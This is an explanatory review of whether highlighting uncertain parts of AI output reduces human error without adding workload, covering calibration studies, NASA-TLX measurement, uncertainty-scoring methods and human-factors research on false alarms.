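# Does highlighting a model's uncertainty reduce human error without adding cognitive load?

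## What highlighting is and how its effects are measured

Uncertainty highlighting marks the parts of an AI system's output that are most likely to be wrong. The software shades or underlines a word, a number or a whole sentence so that the user knows where to check first. Developers have tried it on program code, translations, speech transcripts and written answers.

Suppose a person asks an AI system about the Channel Tunnel and receives this sentence: "The Channel Tunnel links Folkestone in England with Coquelles in France, is about 50 kilometres long and opened in 1984." The tunnel opened in 1994, but the rest is right. If the sentence appears in ordinary type, a reader who does not know the date has no particular reason to doubt it. If "1984" is shaded yellow, does the reader catch the mistake more often, and how much extra time and mental effort does the shading require?

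The unshaded sentence is *plain output*, an AI output shown without highlights. The yellow shading is a *highlight*, a visible mark used to warn the user that this part may be wrong. Some systems highlight whole claims. Others highlight single *tokens*, the units of text that a language model produces. A token is a word or part of a word, so "1984" might be one token or two.

The software estimates which passages are doubtful, and it is sometimes wrong. If it had shaded "50 kilometres" instead, that highlight would have been a *false alarm*, a highlight on something correct, and the unshaded "1984" would have been a *miss*, an error with no highlight. *Precision* is the share of highlights that fall on real errors, and *recall* is the share of real errors that are highlighted. If an AI-written report contains five errors and the software places eight highlights, four of them on errors, precision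 is 4/8, or 50%, and recall is 4/5, or 80%, with four false alarms and one miss. Shading every word would give perfect recall but wouldn't help the reader find the errors.

### How well people judge AI answers unaided

Highlights would add little if readers could already tell which answers to doubt. Researchers study this through *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and how often the output is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence each, about 80 of them are right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) plots accuracy against stated confidence, so perfect calibration falls on the diagonal and overconfidence falls below it.

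A common summary figure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, with more weight on the fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. If someone is 90% confident in each of twenty answers and gets twelve right, and 50% confident in each of twenty more and gets ten right, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 30 points and zero, and the error is 15 points. The error doesn't show whether the person is overconfident or underconfident, so a plot is needed to tell which.

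In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) applied the measure to both people and models. In their first experiment, 122 people each read 40 AI answers with the models' default explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o had answered short trivia questions. Participants tended to overestimate the models' accuracy and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each picked at random, they rated the right answer higher only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities ranked such pairs correctly 75 to 78% of the time.

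That difference is the main reason for interest in highlighting, since the software has usable information about likely errors that readers do not get from the finished text. Confident wording is not much of a guide either. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that about 15% of the answers GPT-4o phrased with strong certainty were wrong. The size of the overestimate in the Steyvers experiment deserves some caution because the researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, which lowered the models' accuracy to between 50 and 63%. All three models are also now old.

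### Errors, time and effort

Highlighting can affect how many errors people leave in the finished work, how long they take, and how hard they find the work. Improving one does not necessarily improve the others. A reader who sees the date "1984" shaded may look it up in an encyclopedia and correct it, which improves accuracy but adds half a minute. Another reader may assume that everything unshaded is correct, finish early and feel no strain, but miss an unshaded error.

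Performance can also be a poor guide to effort. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, surveyed 550 studies that used or reviewed the workload questionnaire she had helped develop at NASA. She noted that people may do well on a difficult task only by taking on an unacceptable workload, and that a monitoring task that looks undemanding can impose a very high workload through boredom. Checking long stretches of mostly correct AI output is arguably a monitoring task.

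All three questions are about how highlighted output compares with plain output. Comparing people who use highlighted AI answers with people who use no AI doesn't isolate the effect of highlighting. Suppose people score 60% alone and 75% with highlighted AI output. If others score 75% with the same output unmarked, the highlights contributed nothing to the gain. The trial therefore needs a group that sees the same output, including the same errors, without highlights.

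Researchers can then record several things. *Final accuracy* is the share of answers, programs or translations that are right once the person is done with them. It is more informative when split by whether the AI was right or wrong. Where the AI was wrong, accuracy is how often people caught its errors, and the remaining cases are *overreliance*, accepting AI output that is wrong. Where the AI was right, accuracy shows how often people made correct output wrong, which is the harm to expect from false alarms. *Time* is simple to log, but studies differ in which responses they count. *Edits* show where people changed the text, though a change can make it worse. *Checks made*, such as opening a source or running a test, show whether the highlights steered attention even if the end result stayed the same.

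Recognising that an answer is doubtful does not always enable people to correct it. In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models open their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure". In the cases where the phrase matched the model's internal probability, people's estimates followed the models' accuracy more closely, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no better. Most of them lacked the knowledge to improve on the AI. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants gave the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Similarly, a reader who sees "1984" shaded may be unable to correct the date without looking it up.

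### Why trust ratings cannot stand in for error rates

Many studies also ask people how much they trusted the system or how useful they found it. These ratings are easy to collect, but they can indicate the opposite of the actual effect.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recorded most of the relevant measures side by side, although they did not study highlighting. Their 162 participants judged fifteen AI-extracted facts from three popular articles about threatened animals. The researchers had planted wrong answers so that on average 30% were false. One group checked the facts against the full article, another against three retrieved paragraphs, and a third against an explanation written by a language model.

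| | Full article | Retrieved paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Workload (0–20) | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Usefulness of the support (1–5) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| AI answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Accuracy, all answers | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers caught (arithmetic) | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |

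The AI explanation does best on speed, trust and usefulness, and roughly ties with the retrieved paragraphs on workload. Overall accuracy was lower with it, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The harm appears only on wrong answers, where Irons and colleagues report that the explanation group detected significantly fewer than either other group. The bottom row of the table gives a rough estimate of the size of this effect. With 30% of answers wrong, the share of wrong answers caught equals (0.3 + accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6, which for the explanation group is (0.3 + 0.808 − 0.865) / 0.6, or about 0.41. The same figures imply that this group accepted about 98% of the right answers, which is why its overall accuracy looked tolerable.

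People who reported more trust in the AI also accepted more of its answers, whether or not those answers were correct, with a correlation of 0.57. Similarly, if highlighting makes an interface look carefully designed, users may like and trust it more but still overlook an error that isn't highlighted.

### The NASA Task Load Index

Cognitive load, or workload, is the mental effort a task demands. Researchers usually measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that people fill in just after doing a task. Hart and Lowell Staveland published it in 1988 for use in aviation, and it has since spread to nearly every kind of interface. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) reports that 522 papers published between 2006 and 2024 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, used it.

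The NASA-TLX has six scales. The wording below is abridged from *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025). The ratings come from one of the 18 participants in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), who designed criteria for judging whether an AI system is fair and then rated the work from 0 to 21.

| Scale | What the person rates | One person's rating |
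|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | how much thinking and perceiving the task took | 20 |
| Physical demand | how much physical activity it took | 5 |
| Temporal demand | how much time pressure they felt | 1 |
| Performance | how successful they were (low = successful) | 1 |
| Effort | how hard they had to work | 21 |
| Frustration | how irritated, stressed or discouraged they felt | 1 |

In the original procedure, the person picks the scale in each of the fifteen possible pairs that contributes more to their workload, which gives each scale a weight from 0 to 5. The score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by fifteen. Most researchers now skip the weighting and take the *raw* average. For the person above, that is 49/6, or about 8.2 out of 21, a moderate score even though they rated mental demand and effort at or near the maximum.

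The choice between weighted and raw scores can matter. Hart found 29 studies that compared the two, and the raw version was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, so Hart concluded that either seemed acceptable. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (Pahr and Di Bartolomeo, 2025) reports a survey in which the same ratings gave a score of 65 out of 100 with weights and 52 without, because people gave mental and temporal demand the heaviest weights. Only seven people completed that version of the survey, so the example is just an illustration.

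Studies of AI tools often shorten the questionnaire further. Irons and colleagues dropped physical and temporal demand, while *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports five scales, omitting physical demand. Removing physical demand is sensible for desk work, but it changes the score. The fairness participant scores 8.2 on six scales, 8.8 on five and 10.8 on the four that Irons and colleagues kept, although the person's experience is the same. This does little harm within one experiment, since the highlighted and plain groups fill in the same form, but it makes scores from different studies harder to compare. Hart holds that researchers who delete scales must establish the validity of the new instrument before using it.

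Averaging can also hide differences on individual items. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compared the effort people expected from a task done with AI help with the effort they reported afterwards. The five-item average showed no difference, but on three of the items people had expected less effort than they later reported. An average could likewise hide the effect of a highlight that raised mental demand and lowered frustration.

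The performance scale runs from "good" to "poor" while the others run from "low" to "high", and Babaei and colleagues warn that this can lead to accidental rating errors. The scale also depends on people's own view of their success. Someone who never noticed that 1984 was wrong will probably rate the job a success, which will lower their workload score. This may explain some of the low workload that Irons and colleagues measured in the explanation group, though their averages cannot show whether it does.

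Babaei and colleagues question NASA-TLX as a whole. In their validation experiment, they found little evidence that it responds to the differences that interface researchers care about, so an unchanged score may not show that workload stayed the same. Kosch, Karolus and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Measuring Cognitive Workload in Human-Computer Interaction*, add that a single score taken after the task gives little information about how load rose and fell during it, for instance when a reader came to a highlight.

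Other methods measure cognitive load without asking people for their opinion. Researchers can give people a second task at the same time and treat poorer performance as a sign of load, which *Telelife* (2021) describes as rough and suited mainly to the laboratory. They can also track eye movements. Experiments in *Workload-Aware Systems and Interfaces for Cognitive Augmentation* (2020) used these to classify levels of workload with 88 to 99% accuracy as people's eyes followed a moving target. A third option is to measure pupil size, which *A short review and primer on pupillometry in human computer interaction* (2016) recommends as a reliable and fairly cheap index of mental effort, although changes in room lighting distort the reading.

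## How software decides which passages to highlight

To shade "1984" in the sentence about the Channel Tunnel, the software needs a score for each word or claim that rises with the chance of an error, and a threshold above which it shades the text. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) sorts the methods that use only the language model itself into three families: generation probability, agreement between several answers, and confidence that the model states in words or numbers. Other methods add resources such as labelled examples of errors, a small network that reads the model's internal states, or a second model with access to reference documents.

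### Generation probability

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and the software picks one. The *generation probability* is the probability of the chosen token. Obtaining it takes almost no extra computation, since the model already computes these probabilities to write.

Villavicencio and colleagues turned these probabilities into word scores for answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote to medical questions. They removed punctuation, averaged the logarithms of the token probabilities within each word, and computed

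uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log probability)

Suppose the model writes "1984" as two tokens, "19" with probability 0.9 and "84" with probability 0.4. The logarithms are −0.105 and −0.916, their average is −0.511, and exp(−0.511) is 0.60. Subtracting that from 1 gives the word a score of 0.40. Averaging keeps long words from scoring higher just because they contain more tokens. In the researchers' interface, a darker red background meant a higher score, and users could set the highlighting threshold.

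The score measures how predictable a word was, and a correct word can be unpredictable. Asked for a function that adds up a list of prices, a model might give the variable name "total" a probability of 0.4, "result" 0.3 and "price_sum" 0.1. Any of them would work, but "total" scores 0.6, higher than the wrong year above. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) give a prose example in *SPANUQ*, "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901". Only the year is wrong (she shared the physics prize in 1903), but "physicist" gets a moderate score because other words could easily have followed "Polish".

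Highlighting based on probability can miss errors that the model makes confidently. If a false date is common in the training text, the model may give it a probability of 0.98. Its uncertainty score is then only 0.02, and a threshold low enough to catch it would highlight most of the page. An early mistake can also cause later ones to receive low uncertainty scores, because the model calculates each probability from the preceding text. If a program uses the wrong variable on line 3, the same variable may be the most probable choice on line 8.

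Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, measured how well token probabilities locate errors in code. They collected GPT-4o's solutions to 1,368 programming problems, tested them, and had stronger models repair most of the failed programs with as few changes as possible. They counted the lines changed in the repairs as wrong. When a wrong line was paired at random with a right one, GPT-4o's token probabilities identified the wrong line 61% of the time. For Qwen2.5-Coder, a smaller open model from Alibaba, the figure was 55%. Both figures are well below the 75 to 78% that Steyvers and colleagues found for whole answers. The tasks differ, but detecting a doubtful answer seems easier than locating the doubtful part of it.

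### Agreement between repeated answers

Another approach is to give the model the same prompt many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and see which statements change. Zhang and colleagues compared one main answer with 20 further samples. A language model split the main answer into claims and classified each sample as supporting, contradicting or omitting each claim. A claim's score is the number of samples that contradicted it divided by the number that either supported or contradicted it. If the main answer dates the tunnel to 1984, and 12 samples date it to 1994, four date it to 1984 and four omit the date, the claim scores 12/16, or 0.75.

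Because this method compares meanings, a change in wording alone has little effect. For code, Gros and Devanbu compared the text of the samples directly. Their score ranked pairs of lines correctly 72% of the time for both GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder, clearly better than token probability.

Sampling misses errors that the model makes consistently. Zhang and colleagues had five people judge 2,000 claims written by Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and 18.6% of the claims were wrong. Of the claims contradicted by at least half of the samples that supported or contradicted them, 78% were wrong. The sampling verdicts matched the human judgments for 89.4% of claims. These figures imply that sampling caught only about 60% of the wrong claims. For the other 40%, most of the samples that mentioned the claim repeated the mistake. Sampling also takes ten to twenty times as much computing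 as generating a single answer.

### Confidence the model states

Developers can also ask the model how confident it is. Villavicencio and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini state its confidence as a percentage for each whole answer and, in another version of the interface, for each step of its reasoning. Gros and Devanbu asked for a confidence rating for every line of code, and these ratings ranked pairs of lines correctly 75% of the time on GPT-4o's programs and 71% on Qwen's. So stated confidence can be about as useful as repeated sampling, and it takes much less computation.

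The results vary widely with the model and the wording of the question, though. When Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B whether its claims were true, it predicted "True" for 93.8% of them. When a true claim was paired with a false one, the model gave "True" a higher probability for the true claim only 53% of the time. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) report that stated confidence is sensitive to the wording of the prompt, and that models trained for conversation are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer supplied by the user. A developer might therefore get more useful ratings by presenting the text as someone else's work.

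### Detectors trained on labelled errors

A trained detector is usually a separate model. Developers train it on AI outputs in which people have marked or corrected the errors, then run it on new text to get a probability of error for each word or passage. Because it learns from marked errors rather than from how predictable each word is, it can learn that a choice between "total" and "result" is harmless. Researchers have trained a detector for code on programmers' edits, and translation tools use detectors that estimate quality without a reference translation.

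Zhang and colleagues point to two related projects for general text: FAVA, a language model fine-tuned to find and edit false passages, and Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 competition for systems that locate such passages. They note that the competing systems relied on rules of thumb to decide where a passage begins and ends. These boundaries matter because a reader who sees a whole sentence highlighted must still work out which word is wrong.

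When a detector fails, the cause is typically unfamiliar material. A detector learns the kinds of error in its training examples, so it may do poorly on a new subject or a newer model's output. Retraining it each time developers replace the model that writes the text is hard because human labels are slow to collect.

### Probes on internal states

A language model represents every token as a long list of numbers at each of its layers. A *probe* is a small network that predicts a property of the text from these numbers. Zhang and colleagues' system, SpanUQ, uses a probe to find claims and score their uncertainty at the same time.

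The software runs the model once over the answer and averages its internal states from three layers (22, 24 and 26 out of 40 in Qwen3-14B). A probe then processes this average using 32 slots, each of which can attach to one passage. For each slot, it estimates where the passage starts and ends, whether it is a real claim, and its uncertainty between 0 and 1. It feeds these estimates back in for a second round and discards the unused slots. In the researchers' illustration, the probe gives "Polish physicist" an uncertainty of 0.08, "the Nobel Prize" 0.12 and "1901" 0.81.

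The 20-sample procedure supplied the training labels for about 256,000 claims, so SpanUQ learns to predict which claims would change if the model answered again. It gets much of the benefit of repeated sampling while adding less than 3% to the time of a single pass through the model. But like repeated sampling, it can miss an error that recurs in every sample, because the training label for that error is zero uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that readers may rely too much on unflagged passages. SpanUQ also needs access to the model's internal states and a separate probe for each model.

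Gros and Devanbu avoided the access problem by running GPT-4o's code through a much smaller open model and training a probe on the smaller model's internal states. The probe ranked pairs of lines correctly 76% of the time when its training data included similar problems. When they trained it on three of the four problem collections and tested it on the fourth, the figure fell to between 55 and 67%. Results were weakest on the collection drawn from real software projects, which most resembles ordinary programming. A probe that performs well on a benchmark may therefore need new training data before it is useful in a particular workplace.

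### Checking against sources

The methods described so far look for signs of error in the text or in the model. A second model can instead compare the text with documents. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, built such a system for questions about heart disease, using guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology (ESC).

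OpenAI's GPT-5.4 first answered each question from memory. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answer into individual claims and separated those about the guidelines from those about the patient, which no guideline can confirm. The software then retrieved the five guideline passages most similar to each guideline claim. GPT-4.1-mini judged the claim supported, refuted or unverifiable, citing a passage and giving a one-line reason. The system then rewrote refuted claims, but an interface could highlight them instead.

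This method can catch a confident error if the collection contains the right passage and the software finds it. It can fail if the retrieved passage concerns a different group of patients or if the verifier misreads the passage. The software may also highlight a correct claim because the collection lacks the document that supports it or because the claim follows a different edition of the guideline.

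### Training on human preferences

A chatbot's probabilities differ from those of its base model, the version first trained on large amounts of text. Developers usually train the base model further on people's judgments of which of two answers is better, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude from earlier studies that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves.

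*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for this, which is that RLHF exaggerates majority preferences. Take two words that the model was equally likely to write before this training, and suppose a share p of people prefer the first. Under the standard form of the training objective, the best policy writes the first word with probability

p^(1/β) / (p^(1/β) + (1 − p)^(1/β))

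where β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. With p = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the result is about 0.98. A mild preference has become near certainty, and the other word, which 40% of people liked better, now has a probability of 2%. If it appears in an answer, a highlighter that uses generation probability will treat it as highly suspect.

Some experimental evidence supports this, though it comes from an old model. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compares the base and chat versions of Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, on reworded questions. The chat version's answers depended more on the wording, while the base version was well calibrated even on single phrasings. Other kinds of further training can help. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025), training with a reward based on the model's own token-level confidence improved calibration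 on mathematics and multiple-choice questions without reducing accuracy.

Developers can also rescale the probabilities afterwards. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes temperature scaling as a widely used method that adjusts how sharply the probabilities concentrate on the leading options. Rescaling helps if the interface shows percentages but may do little for highlighting. Gros and Devanbu rescaled GPT-4o's token probabilities with a simple curve, which cut the expected calibration error on lines of code from 0.29 to 0.01. But the rescaled values were only about 3% better, measured by squared error, than giving every line the same average probability. Nearly all the values had moved close to that average, so they were well calibrated but couldn't be used to locate the errors.

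Developers have published little on how well calibrated their newest models are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent releases or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They call the review illustrative and say they may have missed isolated cases.

### Access to token probabilities

Outside developers can use generation probability only if the company that runs the model supplies it, and companies no longer do so for some of the strongest commercial models. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to omit log probabilities from requests unless the reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the most capable of the family, do not. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers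 reported that models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 still returned probabilities for the tokens in their output, but that requests for the probabilities of alternative tokens often caused server errors.

Google has made a similar change. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked why Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash did not return log probabilities when Gemini 2.5 Flash did. The reply said this was intended and that log probabilities "are no longer returned for 3.X models".

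Even with access, the probabilities may be less informative for models that reason at length before answering. The answer follows from the reasoning, so every token in it can have a high probability even if the reasoning contained an early mistake. Developers who build on these commercial models must rely on repeated sampling, stated confidence, separate detectors or checks against sources. Those who run open models on their own computers can still use all the methods.

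### The threshold

Whatever the method, someone must choose the score above which the software highlights a word. Lowering the threshold catches more errors and adds more false alarms. The precision that results also depends on how many errors the text contains:

precision = (e × r) / (e × r + (1 − e) × f)

Here e is the share of words that are wrong, r is recall, and f is the share of correct words that the software highlights.

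Suppose a 1,000-word text contains 20 wrong words, and the software highlights 70% of the wrong words and 5% of the right ones. It would correctly highlight 14 errors, miss six, and highlight 49 correct words by mistake. Precision would be 22% (14 of 63 highlights), so a reader would have to check four or five highlights, on average, to find one error. If 100 of the words were wrong, the same software would highlight 70 errors and 45 correct words, for a precision of 61%.

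| Wrong words in 1,000 | Wrong words highlighted | Right words highlighted | True highlights | False alarms | Misses | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% | 5% | 70 | 45 | 30 | 61% |
| 20 | 70% | 5% | 14 | 49 | 6 | 22% |
| 5 | 70% | 5% | 3.5 | 50 | 1.5 | 7% |
| 20, lower threshold | 90% | 15% | 18 | 147 | 2 | 11% |
| 20, higher threshold | 50% | 1% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 51% |

The first three rows show the same detector on the output of increasingly accurate models. Precision falls from 61% to 7% because there are fewer errors to find but almost as many right words to highlight by mistake. Better models therefore make highlights less precise unless the detector improves too, and catching more errors would not be enough. With 20 wrong words, a detector that caught all of them but still highlighted 5% of the right words would have a precision of 29%. To get back to 61% at the original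 recall, it would need a false alarm rate of about 0.9% instead of 5%.

The calculation also assumes that the remaining errors are as easy to detect as before, but they may be harder. Gros and Devanbu's larger probe ranked pairs of lines correctly 83% of the time on Qwen2.5-Coder's programs and 78% on GPT-4o's. They suggest that Qwen, the weaker model, made more frequent and possibly more obvious mistakes, though the probe also fitted Qwen better because it read that model's internal states.

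Raising the threshold restores some precision but leaves more errors unmarked. Whether to raise it depends on how people respond to frequent false alarms and how much harm an unmarked error does.

### Measured precision

Zhang and colleagues' human labels allow a comparison of several methods on the same claims. The researchers report the error rate that remains after removing the 20% of claims with the highest uncertainty scores. Comparing this with the original error rate gives the share of removed claims that were wrong, which is the precision an interface would have had if it had highlighted them. With SpanUQ, for example, the error rate fell from 18.6% to 10.5%, so about 51% of the removed claims were wrong, calculated as (18.6 − 0.8 × 10.5)/0.2.

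| Method, on Qwen3-14B's claims | Precision (arithmetic) | Recall (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of claims at random | 19% | 20% |
| Stated confidence | 27% | 29% |
| Token entropy | 32% | 35% |
| SpanUQ | 51% | 55% |

Token entropy, which is related to generation probability, measures how widely the model spread its probability over the possible next tokens. It works better than highlighting claims at random, but two out of three highlights would still fall on correct claims. SpanUQ does much better but would still miss nearly half of the errors. Almost one claim in five was wrong in this test. With a more accurate model, a larger share of the same detectors' highlights would fall on correct claims.

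Masimov and colleagues tested the check against sources on a stronger model and with more demanding questions. They ran 160 questions through four versions of the search for guideline passages, three times each. The verifier refuted claims 606 times. The researchers audited every case by hand, and a practising internist confirmed the errors. Only 284 of the 606 (47%) were true hallucinations, in which the claim contradicted the guidelines. Another 235 were the verifier's own mistakes. In 50 cases the claim was correct according to another source, and in 37 it followed a different edition of the guideline. The share of true hallucinations ranged from 44.7 to 50.6% across the four versions, and was highest when the software searched only the relevant section of the relevant guideline.

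The 37 claims from other editions arguably count as useful, since a doctor might well want a warning that a recommendation has changed. Including them would raise precision to 53%. But the 606 instances include many repeats of the same claim across runs. If each distinct claim counts once, 59 of 160 (37%) were true hallucinations.

Recall was modest as well. A single run flagged 35.6 to 41.2% of the 59 confirmed errors, and three runs together flagged 71 to 80%. These figures may be too high, because the 59 include only errors that the system flagged at least once. To look for missed errors, the internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts. From that sample, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 6.7%), or about 452 of all 14,274, compared with 284 flagged. All five errors found in the sample were near misses,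 such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170.

If the estimate is right, it follows that about 5% of all the claims were wrong and that the verifier flagged about 2% of the claims that did not contradict the guidelines. This false alarm rate is lower than in the 1,000-word example, but more than half of the flags were still on claims that were not hallucinations.

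A second verifier can make highlighting more precise. Masimov and colleagues gave the same claims and passages to GPT-5.4, which also refuted 383 of the 606 claims that the first verifier had refuted. Of these 383, 234 were true hallucinations. Highlighting only the claims both models refuted would therefore have had a precision of 61% and missed 50 of the 284 real errors among the 606 (calculated from these counts). Disagreement between the verifiers also helped identify errors the first had missed. Among the claims that the first verifier accepted and the internist reviewed, three of the 11 that GPT-5.4 disputed were wrong, compared with two of the 89 others.

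## How people respond to warnings that are often wrong

Current detectors highlight many correct words, so the value of highlighting depends on how people respond to warnings that are often false. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, examined this question long before language models existed. They mostly studied aids that either give a warning or give none, such as cockpit alarms, alerts about aircraft on conflicting courses and systems that flag suspicious bags.

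### Compliance and reliance

An alarm affects people both when it sounds and when it is silent. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, define *compliance* as the tendency to take the action an alert calls for, and *reliance* as the tendency not to act while there is no alert. A reader complies by looking up the opening date of the Channel Tunnel because "1984" is shaded, and relies by not checking "50 kilometres" because it is unshaded.

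Joachim Meyer, who introduced the distinction, argued that compliance should depend on precision, and reliance on how often the absence of a warning is correct. In the earlier example of 20 errors in 1,000 words, precision was 22%, but only six of the 937 unmarked words were wrong. A rational reader would expect most highlights to be false alarms but still trust almost every unmarked word. More false alarms should therefore weaken only compliance, and more misses only reliance.

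*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006; published as a journal article in 2007) tested whether people's compliance and reliance are independent. In the study, 32 students at the University of Illinois did two tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting ball away from the edge of a box, and they pressed a key whenever a gauge left its permitted range. The researchers deliberately made the gauge hard to read. Students had to combine a bar showing thousands with a needle showing hundreds, then compare the result with a permitted range such as 5,500 plus or minus 800.

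After practice, each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge left its range in half of them. One group worked unaided. The other three heard a synthetic voice when the aid detected a failure. The first aid was always right. The second caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials, so 56% of its warnings were correct. The third never gave a false alarm but missed 32 failures. The second and third aids were each right in 60% of trials. The researchers told students which kind of error to expect.

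| | No aid | Perfect aid | Many false alarms | Many misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures announced | none | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| False alarms | none | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Detection score (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Seconds to report a failure | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |
| Seconds to report an announced failure | – | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |

The detection score measures how well people told real failures from normal readings, and a score of zero means guessing. Students who heard many false alarms scored significantly worse than students with no aid and took more than twice as long to report a failure. Even when the alert was real, they were about four times slower than students with the perfect aid, which suggests that they checked the gauge before responding. Students whose aid missed many failures were not significantly slower or less accurate than students with no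 aid. They responded to its rare alerts as fast as students with the perfect aid, so the misses had not reduced their compliance with alerts.

The joystick task showed how the aid's errors affected reliance. Dixon and colleagues measured tracking error in the seconds before any failure or alert. It averaged 182 in the group with many misses, compared with roughly 100 to 130 in the unaided and perfect-aid groups. The researchers attribute the difference to students watching the gauge for failures that the aid might not announce, which is sensible when the aid misses four failures in five. But tracking error was even higher, at 243, in the group with many false alarms, whose aid never missed a failure. These students evidently kept watching the gauge when the voice was silent, although they could have ignored it.

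False alarms thus weakened both compliance and reliance, while misses weakened only reliance. Dixon and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The frequent voice alerts may have been distracting in themselves. False alarms are also more noticeable than misses, so people may have judged the aid to be poor overall without distinguishing between its two kinds of error. Finally, students may have looked at the gauge in advance to judge the next alert faster, although their slow responses make this less likely.

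The groups had only seven or eight students each, and the difference in tracking between the two faulty aids was not statistically significant. Results from other laboratories are also mixed. In a simulated chemical plant, Gérard and Manzey (2010) found that small changes in how often the absence of an alarm was correct strongly affected people's behaviour, while similar changes in how often alarms were correct did not. There is good evidence that frequent false alarms can make an aid worse than none, but the claim that false alarms always do more harm than misses is too strong.

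### Where the 70% figure comes from

Wickens and Dixon (2007) tried to find the accuracy below which an aid does more harm than good. They collected experiments that compared people using an imperfect aid with people who had the same raw information but no aid, and in which participants had been warned or trained about the aid's errors. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a technical report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes this method and reports 16 studies that yielded 35 comparisons.

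The measure of the aid was its overall accuracy, which researchers usually call reliability:

overall accuracy = (hits + correct silences) / (hits + correct silences + misses + false alarms)

Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison +1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons got +2 or −2 because a study had tested several accuracy levels and found significant differences between them. The straight line they fitted through the scores crossed zero at an overall accuracy of 70% (95% confidence interval 63 to 77%). Below that accuracy, an aid was more likely to hurt performance than to help it.

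Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis because the FAA needed to know whether a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to put on controllers' main radar display. They saw a weakness in the scores because statistical significance depends on the size of the experiment as well as the size of the effect. They replaced the scores with effect sizes, which measure the difference between aided and unaided performance in standard deviations. They also dropped seven of the 16 studies, mostly for lack of a usable unaided comparison, and added three others.

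Their line was

effect size = 7.11 × overall accuracy − 4.64

which crosses zero at 65%, close to the original figure. But the confidence interval ran from 39 to 72%, and overall accuracy explained only 24% of the variation in effect sizes. Only two of their 12 studies contained any negative effects. Both came from the same research group and used similar flight tasks, and one was the 2007 article by Dixon and colleagues. Rein and colleagues point out that without these two studies there would be no crossing point at all.

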